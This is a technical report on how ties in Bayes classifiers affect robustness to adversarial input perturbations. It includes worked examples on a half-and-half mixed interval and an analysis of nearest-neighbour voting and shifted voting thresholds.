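# Ties in Bayes classifiers and the robustness of classification

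## What the Bayes classifier leaves undecided

A classifier is a rule that assigns every possible input, such as a photograph, a laboratory reading or the text of an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. Binary classification has two classes, 0 and 1. An input rarely determines its class completely. For example, two patients with the same laboratory reading may differ in whether they have the disease. Even someone who knew the statistics perfectly would therefore make errors. A Bayes classifier is a rule that makes as few errors as possible, and statisticians use it as the benchmark for classifiers learned from data.

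There can be many Bayes classifiers for the same data. The choice of label doesn't affect the error rate where both classes are equally likely, because either label is wrong half the time, or where no inputs occur. But it can affect robustness, which is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input slightly. Neural networks are often not robust, and changes to an image that are too small to see can make a network misclassify it.

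### The error formula and the best rule

Write p0(x) for the density of class-0 inputs at x, multiplied by how common class 0 is, and p1(x) for the same quantity for class 1. These are the class weights. Over all inputs they add up to 1, so if nine emails in ten are legitimate, the weight of the legitimate class adds up to 0.9. A classifier is fully described by the set A of inputs to which it gives label 1. It errs on the class-0 inputs inside A and on the class-1 inputs outside it, so its probability of error, the standard risk, is

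R(A) = ∫_A p0(x) dx + ∫_Aᶜ p1(x) dx,

where Aᶜ is everything outside A. To find the best A, replace the second integral by the total weight of class 1 minus the part of that weight inside A:

R(A) = ∫ p1(x) dx − ∫_A (p1(x) − p0(x)) dx.

The first term is the same for every classifier. The second can be minimized by deciding separately for each point x whether to put it in A. Including x lowers the risk if p1(x) is larger than p0(x) and raises it if p1(x) is smaller. The best rule therefore gives label 1 where p1 exceeds p0 and label 0 where p0 exceeds p1, and the lowest possible risk is the integral of the smaller of the two weights.

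The same reasoning gives the price of departing from the rule. Wherever a classifier A disagrees with a Bayes classifier A*, it pays the larger weight in place of the smaller, so

R(A) − R(A*) = ∫ |p1(x) − p0(x)| dx, taken over the inputs on which A and A* disagree.

This difference is the excess risk. Statisticians often write it with η(x) = p1/(p0 + p1), the probability that an input at x belongs to class 1. The excess risk is then an average over the data in which each disagreement at x contributes |2η(x) − 1|. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) use this notation throughout *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*.

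Suppose a blood test returns one of four readings, and class 1 consists of the patients with the disease. The figures are invented.

| Reading | p0 | p1 | η | Best label | Cost of the other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | either | 0 |
| High | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Off the scale (no patient has it) | 0 | 0 | undefined | either | 0 |

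The lowest possible risk is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.20, and four different classifiers reach it.

### The tie set

The tie set consists of all inputs at which p0 = p1, including those at which both are zero. The integrand of the excess risk is zero there, so every labelling of the tie set is optimal, however irregular. If the tie set is an interval, a classifier may give all of it one label, cut it in the middle, or alternate the labels in stripes of any width, and its standard risk is still minimal. Frank (2024) likewise notes in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that the points with η = 1/2 can go to either side in any arrangement. Authors who need one definite rule pick a convention, and the choice makes little difference. Audibert and Tsybakov, for example, define their optimal rule by η > 1/2 and shortly afterwards describe the same rule's set by η ≥ 1/2.

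The freedom remains even when the classes have no densities. A finite training set has none, since all its probability sits on separate points. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) handles such cases with a signed measure. This measure assigns to each region the probability that an input falls there and has class 1, minus the probability that an input falls there and has class 0. A classical theorem guarantees that the space has a Hahn decomposition, a split into two parts such that the measure is never negative on any piece of the first and never positive on any piece of the second. Giving label 1 to the first part and label 0 to the second produces a Bayes classifier.

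Textbooks describe the Hahn decomposition as essentially unique because two such decompositions can differ only by a set whose measurable subsets all have signed measure zero. Here the signed measure is the difference between the measures of the two classes, so it is zero wherever these are equal, even if both are large. A region that holds half of all the data can therefore count as negligible for the Hahn decomposition if the two classes are evenly mixed throughout it.

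Bungert and colleagues write that, because the decomposition is not unique, minimising the error gives no control over the set where the two weighted distributions agree, which they call "a potential source of non-robustness in classification". They make this remark while setting up their paper and do not support it with a theorem or an experiment. It means that minimising the error alone does not favour a robust labelling of the tie set over a fragile one. The remark does not address whether actual learning methods produce fragile labellings, and it does not attribute the known failures of neural networks to ties. A classifier can also be fragile without ties. The same paper reproduces a drawing of a Bayes classifier with a straight boundary that fails under attack because of inputs close to the boundary.

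### Ties with data and ties without

The middle reading and the off-scale reading in the table are both ties, but they behave differently in use.

At a tie with data, both weights are positive and equal, so η = 1/2. Inputs do occur there, and the classifier gets half of them wrong whichever label it assigns, but the label determines which class the errors fall on. If the middle reading receives label 1, the test produces false alarms for 15% of all patients and missed cases for 5%; label 0 swaps the two figures. Frank uses this split between the classes to test whether the Bayes classifier is unique. It is unique if the inputs with η = 1/2 have probability zero, or equivalently if every Bayes classifier makes the same amount of error on each class separately.

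At a tie without data, both weights are zero and η is undefined. No ordinary input arrives there, so the label matters only if someone deliberately moves an input there. Frank's test does not distinguish classifiers that differ only at these ties, because it treats two classifiers as equivalent when they agree on all inputs outside a set of probability zero. Yet these ties can fill nearly all of the input space. Bungert and colleagues allow the data distribution to be a finite set of equally likely points, and every other point in the space is then a tie without data. A classifier that minimises the error on a training set can assign any label away from the training points, unless the method that produced it adds some further preference.

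### When ties carry probability

For two smooth densities, ties where there is data usually have zero probability. For example, two bell curves of equal width and equal weight, centred at −1 and 1, cross only at 0, and a single point has zero probability. In the plane, the crossing is a curve, which has no area. When both densities are continuous, the boundary of the Bayes classifier runs through points where p1 − p0 = 0, as Frank notes, so some tie is still present wherever the label changes inside the data.

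Two smooth densities can still tie on a set of positive measure, because smooth curves can coincide on an interval and then separate. If each density is given by a single analytic formula, as with finite mixtures of Gaussians, the two either coincide everywhere or are equal only on a set of measure zero.

Ties can also have positive probability in other circumstances. Two piecewise constant densities, such as histograms, can be equal over a whole interval. Discrete features produce ties whenever the two classes are equally common among inputs that share a value, which happens often with small counts. If the data set itself serves as the distribution, one record of each class with identical features is enough. Labels can also be random by design, as when an experimenter assigns them by tossing a fair coin in some region. In the extreme case, which Bungert and colleagues include among their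 examples, the two classes have the same distribution and are equally common. The input then carries no information about the class, the tie set is the whole space, and every classifier has a standard risk of 1/2.

### Near-ties

Exact equality is a delicate condition. If class 1 becomes 1% more common throughout a tied region, η rises from 0.5 to about 0.5025 and the tie, strictly speaking, is gone. The freedom is almost unchanged, though. Where |η − 1/2| is at most t, each wrong label costs at most 2t, so choosing the worse label on all such inputs raises the risk by at most

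2t × (the probability that an input has |η − 1/2| ≤ t).

If such inputs make up a tenth of the data and t is 0.01, the bound is 0.002, or two additional errors per thousand inputs. A test on 10,000 inputs would hardly reveal this, because reversing all the labels in the region changes the expected number of errors by at most 20, while the difference between the two classifiers' error counts varies by chance by about 32 (the square root of the roughly 1,000 inputs on which they disagree).

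Audibert and Tsybakov build their theory of learning rates on this bound. Their margin assumption limits how common near-ties may be by requiring that, for some constant C and exponent α, the probability that 0 < |η − 1/2| ≤ t is at most C·t^α for every t. Choosing the worse label on all near-ties then adds at most 2C·t^(1+α) to the risk. When two smooth densities cross at an angle on the line, α is typically 1 and the added risk shrinks with the square of t. The "0 <" in the assumption leaves out exact ties. These may have any probability, because the choice of label there does not affect the risk and so cannot slow its convergence.

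Their argument also shows where a learned classifier is likely to depart from the Bayes rule. A plug-in classifier estimates η from the data and gives label 1 where the estimate is at least 1/2. It can choose the worse label at x only if its estimate is off by at least |η(x) − 1/2|, so the closer x is to a tie, the smaller the error needed. In a near-tied region, the labels therefore largely follow the sign of the estimation error. If that sign changes from place to place, the labels change too, but this adds little to the excess risk.

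With more than two classes, only ties for first place matter. If three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 at some input, the first two labels are equally good, and choosing the third raises the probability of error by 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the Bayes classifier must choose the first class, even though the other two are tied. The gap between the two highest probabilities therefore measures how close an input is to a tie. Where there are no data, the classifier can assign any label. Frank mentions ties among several classes in passing but works with two, and Bungert and colleagues list more than two classes as a direction for further research.

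### What an adversary adds

In the usual model of an attack, an adversary can move each input before the classifier labels it. The adversary knows the classifier and the input's true class, and can move the input anywhere within a distance ε, called the budget. The move does not change the true class. For images, a common measure of distance is the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, accuracy can exceed 99% without an adversary, but Frank's paper cites 71% for a method tested against changes of up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

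The adversarial risk of a classifier is its probability of error after such an attack. An input of class 0 now leads to an error if any point of A lies within its reach, and an input of class 1 if any point outside A does, so

R^ε(A) = ∫ p0(x) dx over the inputs within ε of A + ∫ p1(x) dx over the inputs within ε of Aᶜ.

Inputs already on the wrong side also count toward the adversarial risk, since the adversary can leave them where they are. The adversarial risk is therefore never below the standard risk, and Bungert and colleagues write the difference as ε times a kind of perimeter of A. They let the adversary move an input by strictly less than ε, while Frank also allows a move of exactly ε. The two definitions give the same value when the data have densities, but can differ when the data consist of separate points.

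The best rule for the standard risk was easy to find because that risk splits into one decision per point. Frank points out that the adversarial risk does not split, because the label at one point affects every input within ε of it. Two classifiers can therefore agree on almost all data and still differ in adversarial risk, since the adversary needs only one wrongly labelled point within reach, and that point may lie where no input occurs. Frank calls two classifiers with the lowest possible adversarial risk equivalent if every labelling of the inputs on which they disagree keeps the risk at that minimum, and uses this definition in place of agreement on almost all data. Those inputs may have positive probability, since the attack can create regions where the label is free even though the data have no tie there.

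Bungert and colleagues have an example small enough to check by hand. Half of the inputs sit at −1 on the real line and have class 0; the other half sit at 1 and have class 1. Everywhere else is a tie without data. Compare two classifiers, one that gives label 1 to every number from 0 upwards and one that gives label 1 to the number 1 alone. Both label all the data correctly, so both are Bayes classifiers with a standard risk of zero. Under attack, with moves of strictly less than ε, they part ways:

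| Budget | Label 1 from 0 upwards | Label 1 at the number 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

With a small budget, the classifier with its threshold at 0 makes no errors, because neither input can cross the threshold. The second classifier misclassifies every class-1 input under even the smallest perturbation. Once the budget exceeds 1, both inputs can cross the threshold, so the first classifier misclassifies every input, while the second still fails only on class 1. No classifier does better than 1/2 at that point, because both inputs can reach 0 and any label assigned to 0 is wrong for one of them. Which of two equally accurate classifiers is more robust therefore depends on the budget as well as on the labels in the empty space.

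The risk also depends on whether the adversary can move inputs into the space without data. Bungert and colleagues consider a weaker adversary that can move inputs only to places where data occur. In this example, that adversary cannot raise either classifier's risk above zero at budgets below 2. The restriction gives no such protection when a tie occurs where there are data, because the points within reach are themselves possible inputs.

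## Two classes mixed half and half on an interval

Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, give an example in which half of all inputs fall on a tie. The inputs lie between −2 and 2 on the real line, and the class weights are constant on each of three intervals:

| Interval | p0 | p1 | η | Share of the data | Best label |
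|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | 3/16 | 0 | 0 | 3/16 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 2/16 | 2/16 | 1/2 | 8/16 | either |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 5/16 | 1 | 5/16 | 1 |

A Bayes classifier makes no errors on the two outer intervals and misclassifies half of the inputs in the middle one, so its standard risk is 1/4. The adversary in this example has to stay between −2 and 2, so the empty space beyond the ends can be ignored, and "the tie set" below means (−1, 1).

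Bungert and Stinson use the example to study adversarial budgets that shrink to zero. At a fixed budget, simple arithmetic shows how much the labelling of the tie set matters, once we separate the errors the adversary causes from those that occur anyway.

### Splitting the adversarial risk in two

Write P0(S) for the integral of p0 over a set S, which is the probability that an input has class 0 and lies in S, and P1(S) for the same quantity with class 1. Write S^ε for the set of all points less than ε away from some point of S. In this notation, which is close to that of Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, the formula for the adversarial risk becomes

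R^ε(A) = P0(A^ε) + P1((Aᶜ)^ε).

Every point of A is at distance zero from A, so A^ε consists of A itself and a strip around it. The same holds for Aᶜ, whose strip lies inside A. Each of the two probabilities therefore splits into two parts:

P0(A^ε) = P0(A) + P0(strip just outside A)

P1((Aᶜ)^ε) = P1(Aᶜ) + P1(strip just inside A)

The first parts add up to the standard risk, P0(A) + P1(Aᶜ). Bungert and colleagues divide the sum of the two strip terms by ε and call the result the nonlocal perimeter of A. This gives

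adversarial risk = standard risk + ε × nonlocal perimeter.

This is their Proposition 2.7. They prove it by writing both risks as integrals and subtracting one from the other. It holds for every data distribution, including one on a finite set of points, and for every way of measuring distance. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, had already split the error under attack into "natural error" and "boundary error" in the same way. Their defence based on this split, TRADES, trains a network to keep a smooth stand-in for each part small.

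The classifier gives label 0 to inputs in the strip just outside A. It is right about those of class 0, but the adversary can push them into A. It gives label 1 to inputs in the strip just inside A, and the adversary can push those of class 1 out. Both terms count only inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, because the standard risk already includes the others. A small perimeter therefore doesn't by itself make a classifier good. In another of Bungert and Stinson's examples, a classifier has a perimeter of zero because it gives every input the wrong label and the adversary can't cause any more errors.

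The name is easiest to understand in the plane, where a strip of width ε along a smooth curve has an area of roughly ε times the curve's length. Dividing by ε therefore gives something like a length, weighted by how many correctly labelled inputs lie alongside the curve. The quantity is "nonlocal" because it depends on inputs up to ε away from the boundary as well as on the boundary itself. Bungert and colleagues point out that, unlike an ordinary perimeter, it generally changes when A and Aᶜ are swapped, because a different class counts on each side.

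Minimising the adversarial risk thus amounts to minimising the error plus a penalty on the perimeter, so adversarial training can select one Bayes classifier over another.

### Five labellings of the tie set

This comparison uses ε = 0.1, and the classifiers differ only in their strips. They all give label 0 on (−2, −1) and label 1 on (1, 2), so they are all Bayes classifiers with a standard risk of 0.25.

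Suppose the label changes once, from 0 to 1, at a point at least 0.1 from either end of the tie set, say at 0. The class-0 inputs between −0.1 and 0 are classified correctly, but the adversary can push them over the threshold. Their probability is 0.1 × 2/16 = 0.0125. The class-1 inputs between 0 and 0.1 have the same probability, so the adversarial risk is 0.25 + 0.0125 + 0.0125 = 0.275.

If the whole tie set gets label 1, the label changes at −1. The strip to the left of −1, where class 0 has weight 3/16, contributes 0.1 × 3/16 = 0.01875. The strip to the right still contributes 0.0125, and the risk is 0.28125. If the whole tie set gets label 0, the label changes at 1, the strip on the right contributes 0.1 × 5/16 = 0.03125, and the risk is 0.29375. Both choices are slightly worse than a threshold well inside the tie set, because half of the inputs next to such a threshold are already misclassified,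 whereas the inputs on the outer intervals are all classified correctly until the adversary moves those within reach across the threshold. Label 0 has the higher risk only because class 1 is denser on its outer interval than class 0 is on the other. Bungert and Stinson mention a symmetric variant with weight 4/16 on both outer intervals, in which both choices would have risk 0.2875.

If we cut the tie set into ten cells of width 0.2 and alternate the labels, starting with label 0, the first cell has the same label as the interval to its left, and the last cell has the same label as the interval to its right. The label therefore changes nine times, at −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 0.8. Each change has a strip of width 0.1 on either side. The strips touch but don't overlap, so the nine changes add 9 × 0.025 = 0.225, and the adversarial risk is 0.475.

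With finer cells the strips overlap, so each change adds less risk. Once the cell width w is 0.1 or less, the adversary can flip every correctly labelled input in the tie set, which adds 0.25. In the outer interval on each side, a strip of width 0.1 − w is also within reach of a wrongly labelled cell, and the two strips together add (0.1 − w) × (3/16 + 5/16). The total risk is 0.55 − w/2, which is 0.5 for cells of width 0.1, 0.54 for cells of width 0.02, and approaches 0.55 as w approaches 0.

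| Labelling of (−1, 1) | Class-0 inputs the adversary can flip | Class-1 inputs the adversary can flip | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, at least 0.1 from the ends | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.275 |
| All label 1 | 0.01875 | 0.0125 | 0.28125 |
| All label 0 | 0.0125 | 0.03125 | 0.29375 |
| Ten alternating cells, starting with label 0 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 | 0.475 |
| Ever finer alternation (limit) | 0.14375 | 0.15625 | 0.55 |

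The same calculation works for other small budgets ε. A change of label is isolated if it is at least 2ε from every other change and at least ε from the ends of the tie set. Its two strips each have width ε and weight 2/16, so it adds ε × 2/16 + ε × 2/16 = ε/4 to the adversarial risk, and k isolated changes add kε/4.

No Bayes classifier can avoid this increase in risk altogether. It gives label 0 at the left end of the data and label 1 at the right end, so both labels occur arbitrarily close to some point b between the two ends, in the tie set or at its edge. The adversary can flip the label of every input within ε of b. Around b the correctly labelled class has weight at least 2/16, so the flipped inputs that were right have probability at least 2ε × 2/16 = ε/4. At ε = 0.1, the lowest adversarial risk that any Bayes classifier can have here is therefore 0.275.

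The risk of the ten-cell classifier, 0.475, therefore has three parts. No classifier can avoid 0.25 of it, because the classes overlap. Any Bayes classifier adds a further 0.025 because it must change its label somewhere. The remaining 0.2 comes from the choice of labels in the tie set, and a classifier with a single threshold avoids it without making any more ordinary errors.

That isn't always possible. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give a similar-looking example on the interval from 0 to 1, but there the true class itself alternates between cells of width ε, so the Bayes classifier has to alternate too. Its standard risk is 0 and its adversarial risk is 1, while a classifier that always answers "class 1" has a risk of 1/2 on both measures. Gaining robustness in this example requires giving up accuracy, whereas in the tie set a Bayes classifier doesn't have to alternate.

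If we give label 0 to a stretch of the tie set but label 1 to a single number in the middle of it, the standard risk stays the same, but the adversary can now move any class-0 input within ε onto that number. This raises the adversarial risk by 2ε × 2/16 = ε/4, as much as a whole threshold does. Bungert and colleagues warn about such changes and define a version of the perimeter that takes the lowest value obtainable by altering A on a set of probability zero.

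Dividing the added risk by 0.1 gives perimeters of 4/16, 5/16 and 7/16 for the first three rows of the table. Bungert and Stinson give 4/16, 3/16 and 4/16 for the same three labellings. Their figures are limits as the budget shrinks to zero, and in the limit the boundary can shift very slightly to a nearby point where it adds less risk.

Training can produce a classifier similar to the contrived one with ten stripes. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) trained a small network without a defence on a distribution in the plane that included a square where the two classes were mixed half and half. The network's boundary was highly oscillatory.

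### How the adversary uses the stripes

Consider the ten-cell classifier and an input at 0.33. It lies in the cell from 0.2 to 0.4, which has label 0.

1. The adversary looks up the true class. If it is 1, the classifier is already wrong, and the adversary leaves the input where it is.
2. If the true class is 0, the classifier is right, and the adversary looks for the nearest point with label 1. The neighbouring cell starts at 0.4, which is 0.07 away and within the budget of 0.1.
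3. The adversary moves the input to just beyond 0.4. The classifier now answers 1, but the input still counts as class 0, so the answer is wrong.

The same input is safe if the classifier uses a single threshold at 0. The classifier labels it 1, and the nearest point labeled 0 is 0.33 away, farther than the adversary can move the input. If the input's class is 1, the classifier gets it right even under attack.

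The ten-cell classifier leaves only the outer halves of the first and last cells safe from attack. In the eight interior cells, every input is within 0.1 of a change of label, and the average distance is 0.05. As a result, the error rate within the tie set rises from 50% to 95% under attack, compared with 55% for a threshold well inside the interval. Narrower cells reduce the budget an attack needs. With cells of width 0.02, a budget just above 0.01 is enough to flip the label of every input in the tie set except some in the two end cells.

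The adversary needs to know where the label changes near the input, which it could find by querying the classifier at a few nearby points. It also needs to know the input's true class, which is the crucial piece of information inside a tie set. It doesn't need to know the class weights.

To see why, suppose the adversary sees the input and knows the classifier but doesn't know the class. Moving an input from 0.33 to just past 0.4 changes the classifier's answer from 0 to 1. This makes the answer wrong for the half of inputs at 0.33 that have class 0 and right for the half that have class 1. The error rate within the tie set stays at one half whichever inputs the adversary moves and wherever in the set they end up, so the adversary can do damage there only if it knows the class. On the outer intervals, where the input reveals the class, this adversary does as well as a fully informed one.

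### Whether a coin flip has a right answer

One could object that this kind of failure hardly matters, because nobody could work out the right label for an input in the tie set from the input alone. The classifier's label there is a guess, and it seems odd to complain that an adversary can change it.

How much force the objection has depends on what counts as a successful attack. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use into three groups, according to what one compares with the classifier's answer at the moved input:

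- its answer at the original input ("prediction change")
- the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance")
- the true label at the place the input has moved to ("error region")

This report has so far used the corrupted-instance definition of adversarial risk. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it guarantees that the moved input is misclassified. The two definitions agree when moving an input slightly never changes its true label.

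The error-region and corrupted-instance definitions give different results in a tie set, because the error-region definition needs a true label at every point, and here each label has probability one half. One could draw a fresh label at the new position. The classifier would then be wrong half the time wherever the adversary put the input, so an attack within the tie set would achieve nothing. Alternatively, one could treat a fixed rule as the truth. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* points out that an optimal classifier can have an adversarial risk of 0 under the error-region definition, while even the best classifier may have a positive risk under the corrupted-instance definition. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also starts from a true labelling, which by definition has no adversarial perturbations. But if any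 Bayes classifier can serve as the truth, so can the ten-cell labelling, which is perfectly robust when judged against itself.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) defines adversarial risk relative to a reference classifier. An attack counts only if the tested classifier and the reference agree on the original input, and moving the input changes the tested classifier's label but not the reference's. For the ten-cell classifier at ε = 0.1, attacks succeed on 20% of all inputs if the reference has a single threshold at 0, and on none if the reference is the ten-cell classifier itself. Both references have the lowest possible standard risk, so the data cannot show which one is right.

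The prediction-change definition needs no true labels at all, so the objection about coin flips doesn't touch it. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use the corresponding quantity, the probability that an input has both labels within its reach, and call it the boundary susceptibility probability. They prove that for a Bayes classifier the added risk under attack always lies between one half of this probability and the whole of it. Inside the tie set it is exactly one half, because half of the inputs that the adversary can flip were right to begin with. (The learning rates in their paper rest on an assumption that rules out ties with positive probability, but this inequality holds for every distribution.)

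| Labelling of (−1, 1) | Inputs whose predicted label the adversary can change | Risk if the adversary knows the class | Risk if the adversary sees only the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, at least 0.1 from the ends | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| All label 1 | 0.04375 | 0.28125 | 0.26875 |
| All label 0 | 0.05625 | 0.29375 | 0.28125 |
| Ten alternating cells | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Ever finer alternation (limit) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

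Alternation does far worse on the first two measures. In the last column, the ten-cell classifier does as well as the single threshold because its stripes are too far from the outer intervals to expose any input whose class is certain. Someone who expects only uninformed adversaries therefore has no reason to avoid stripes in the interior of a tie set.

Judging an attack against the original label also has a practical advantage, since moved inputs usually have no label of their own. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance definition partly for this reason. But whether the original label is the right standard depends on when the class becomes fixed. With a blood test, the patient has the disease or doesn't, and altering the reading doesn't change that. A classifier that guesses is right about half of the patients with a tied reading, and someone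 who knows the diagnoses can alter the readings to make it wrong about those patients too, raising the error rate from one half to one. The objection fails here because every patient has a right answer.

It succeeds if the label is determined only after the move, for instance if an experimenter tosses a coin for each input once it has reached its final position. An adversary then cannot know the label when choosing the move.

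Many practical cases are closer to the blood test, and often only one class has an adversary. A spammer knows the email is spam and has a motive to disguise it, while the sender of a legitimate email does not want it blocked. If only class-1 inputs move, only one of the two strips counts, and each isolated change of label in the tie set adds ε/8 to the risk instead of ε/4. Ten stripes then raise the risk from 0.25 to 0.3625, and a single threshold raises it to 0.2625.

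## Nearest-neighbour voting on ambiguous data

The one-nearest-neighbour rule stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. On the mixed interval, its labels alternate as finely as the data allow. Its standard risk there approaches the lowest possible value, but its adversarial risk approaches the highest that any Bayes classifier can have.

### The limiting error rate

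In a very large training set, the closest example to an input at x is so near that its own probability of having class 1 is practically η(x) too. The rule errs when the input and the example have different classes. The two classes are independent draws, so this happens with probability

η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η = 2η(1 − η).

The rule's standard risk converges to the average of this quantity over the data. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved that, under some continuity conditions, this limit is at most twice the Bayes risk. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, extended the inequality to all distributions. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summed up the result by saying that, in a sense, the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample.

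A Bayes classifier errs at x with probability r, the smaller of η and 1 − η. The nearest-neighbour rule errs with probability 2r(1 − r), which is larger by r(1 − 2r). This difference is zero when r is 0, where the class is certain, and when r is 1/2, where the classes are tied.

| η at the input | Lowest possible error | Nearest-neighbour limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
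| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

On the mixed interval, η takes only the values 0, 1/2 and 1, so the limiting risk is 1/4, the same as the Bayes risk. The rule makes avoidable errors only on outer inputs whose closest training example lies in the tie set. With n training examples, these errors raise the expected risk above this limit by about 1/(4n), which is 0.0025 for n = 100.

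### The labels inside the tie set

Each training example in the tie set is in effect labelled by a fair coin flip. In a training set of 1,000, about 500 examples fall in the tie set, on average 0.004 apart. Adjacent examples have different labels half the time, so the classifier changes its label about 250 times across the interval from −1 to 1, compared with nine times for the ten-cell classifier.

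An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can reach a stretch of length 0.2 around an input. If that stretch lies inside the tie set, it holds 5% of the data. The attack succeeds if at least one training example in the stretch has the class opposite to the input's true class. Each training example has a probability of 0.025 of being in the stretch and having that class, so the probability that none of n examples does is 0.975ⁿ. This is 8% for 100 examples and about 1 in 100 billion for 1,000.

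The adversarial risk at this budget therefore tends to 0.55, the limit for increasingly fine alternation. More data makes the attack easier because the average distance from a tied input to the nearest example of the other class is about 4/n.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. They define the robustness radius at x as the distance from x to the nearest point with a different predicted label. Suppose that the inputs have a density and that, near x, η is continuous and strictly between 0 and 1. Then for any fixed number k of voting neighbours, the robustness radius at x tends to 0 in probability as the training set grows. The proof places many small, non-overlapping balls close to x. With enough data, each ball contains at least k examples. With enough balls, it is almost certain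 that the k nearest neighbours of one centre all have class 1 and those of another all have class 0.

The theorem requires ambiguity but not a tie, so it also applies where η is 0.9. In that case, however, the problem is visible in the standard risk. The nearest-neighbour rule errs on 18% of inputs when 10% is possible, and a larger k would reduce the test error. At a tie, the test error is the same for every k.

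Where the data leave little doubt about the class, nearest neighbours can be quite robust. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, tested them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Perturbations of size 0.5 that reduced a robust neural network's accuracy to 0% left nearest neighbours with 78%. An attack designed for nearest neighbours produced images that began to look like digits of the other class.

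### Voting among more neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour rule takes a majority vote among the k closest examples. Where η, the probability of class 1, is 0.9, a vote among 400 neighbours almost never goes to class 0. At a tie, where η is 0.5, there is no true majority, so each class wins the vote about half the time however large k is.

A larger k makes the stripes wider. The k nearest neighbours of a tied input occupy a stretch of length about 4k/n, and two inputs farther apart than this share no neighbours, so their votes are independent. With 100,000 training examples and k = 400, the stretch is 0.016 long. About 12 independent votes fit within 0.1 of an input on either side, and the probability that all of them go to the input's true class is 1 in 4,096.

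If k/n tends to zero, the number of separate votes within the adversary's reach grows without limit, and the adversarial risk again tends to 0.55. But the classical conditions for the standard risk to converge to the Bayes risk are that k grows without limit and k/n tends to zero. Keeping k at a fixed fraction of n would stop the stripes from narrowing, but the vote would then always include distant examples.

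Wang and colleagues also show that the rule can be robust when k is large. They require k to be at least a constant times √(d·n·log n)/Δ, where d is the number of dimensions and Δ is a margin that shrinks as the sample size n grows. With that many neighbours, the vote share is close to its expected value at every point simultaneously. The rule is then robust at radius r wherever η stays more than Δ above 1/2, or more than Δ below it, throughout a region slightly larger than the ball of radius r.

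No tied input meets this condition. Their abstract says that the rule's robustness approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier when k grows fast. This isn't true on the mixed interval. Their Bayes classifier gives label 1 at every tie, so its label changes only at −1, but the vote still produces stripes as long as k/n tends to zero.

They consider the required k too high for practical use. One of their experiments separates the digits 1 and 7 using 2,000 training images of 784 pixels each. There, √(d·n·log n) is about 3,450, which exceeds the number of images even before dividing by Δ.

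### Shifting the voting threshold

A simple tie-breaking rule predicts class 0 only if fewer than 40% of the k neighbours have class 1. At a tie, the expected share is 50%, and with k = 400 its standard deviation is √(0.25/400) = 0.025. The threshold is therefore four standard deviations below the mean, and any given tied input receives label 0 with probability about 1 in 40,000.

That alone isn't enough, because the adversary needs only one exception within reach. With 100,000 training examples, the tie set contains nearly 50,000 groups of 400 consecutive examples. Each step along the tie set replaces one example in the group. The share is exactly 40% in about 0.0013% of groups, and the next step lowers it with probability 0.2. The expected number of drops below 40% is therefore 50,000 × 0.000013 × 0.2 = 0.13, so at least 87% of training sets produce no such exception.

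The resulting classifier changes its label once, within a few thousandths of −1, and gives label 1 to practically the whole tie set.

| Rule, with 100,000 training examples | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Majority of 400 neighbours | 0.25 | about 0.54 |
| Class 0 only if the share for class 1 is below 40% | 0.25 | about 0.28 |
| Class 1 only if the share for class 1 is above 60% | 0.25 | about 0.29 |

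A threshold on the vote share can't reach the optimum of 0.275, because that would require changing the label well inside the tie set, and a threshold treats all ties alike.

The 40% threshold mislabels 57% of class 0 and none of class 1, whereas a majority vote mislabels 29% of class 0 and 22% of class 1. If class 1 represents patients with a disease, the 40% threshold misses no patients but produces about twice as many false alarms as the majority vote.

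The shifted threshold also reduces accuracy near ties. Where η is between 0.4 and 0.5, the rule assigns the less likely label, which raises the error at that input by 1 − 2η, or at most 0.2. For two equally weighted bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and 1, the shifted threshold moves the boundary from 0 to −0.20 and raises the standard risk from 15.9% to 16.4%.

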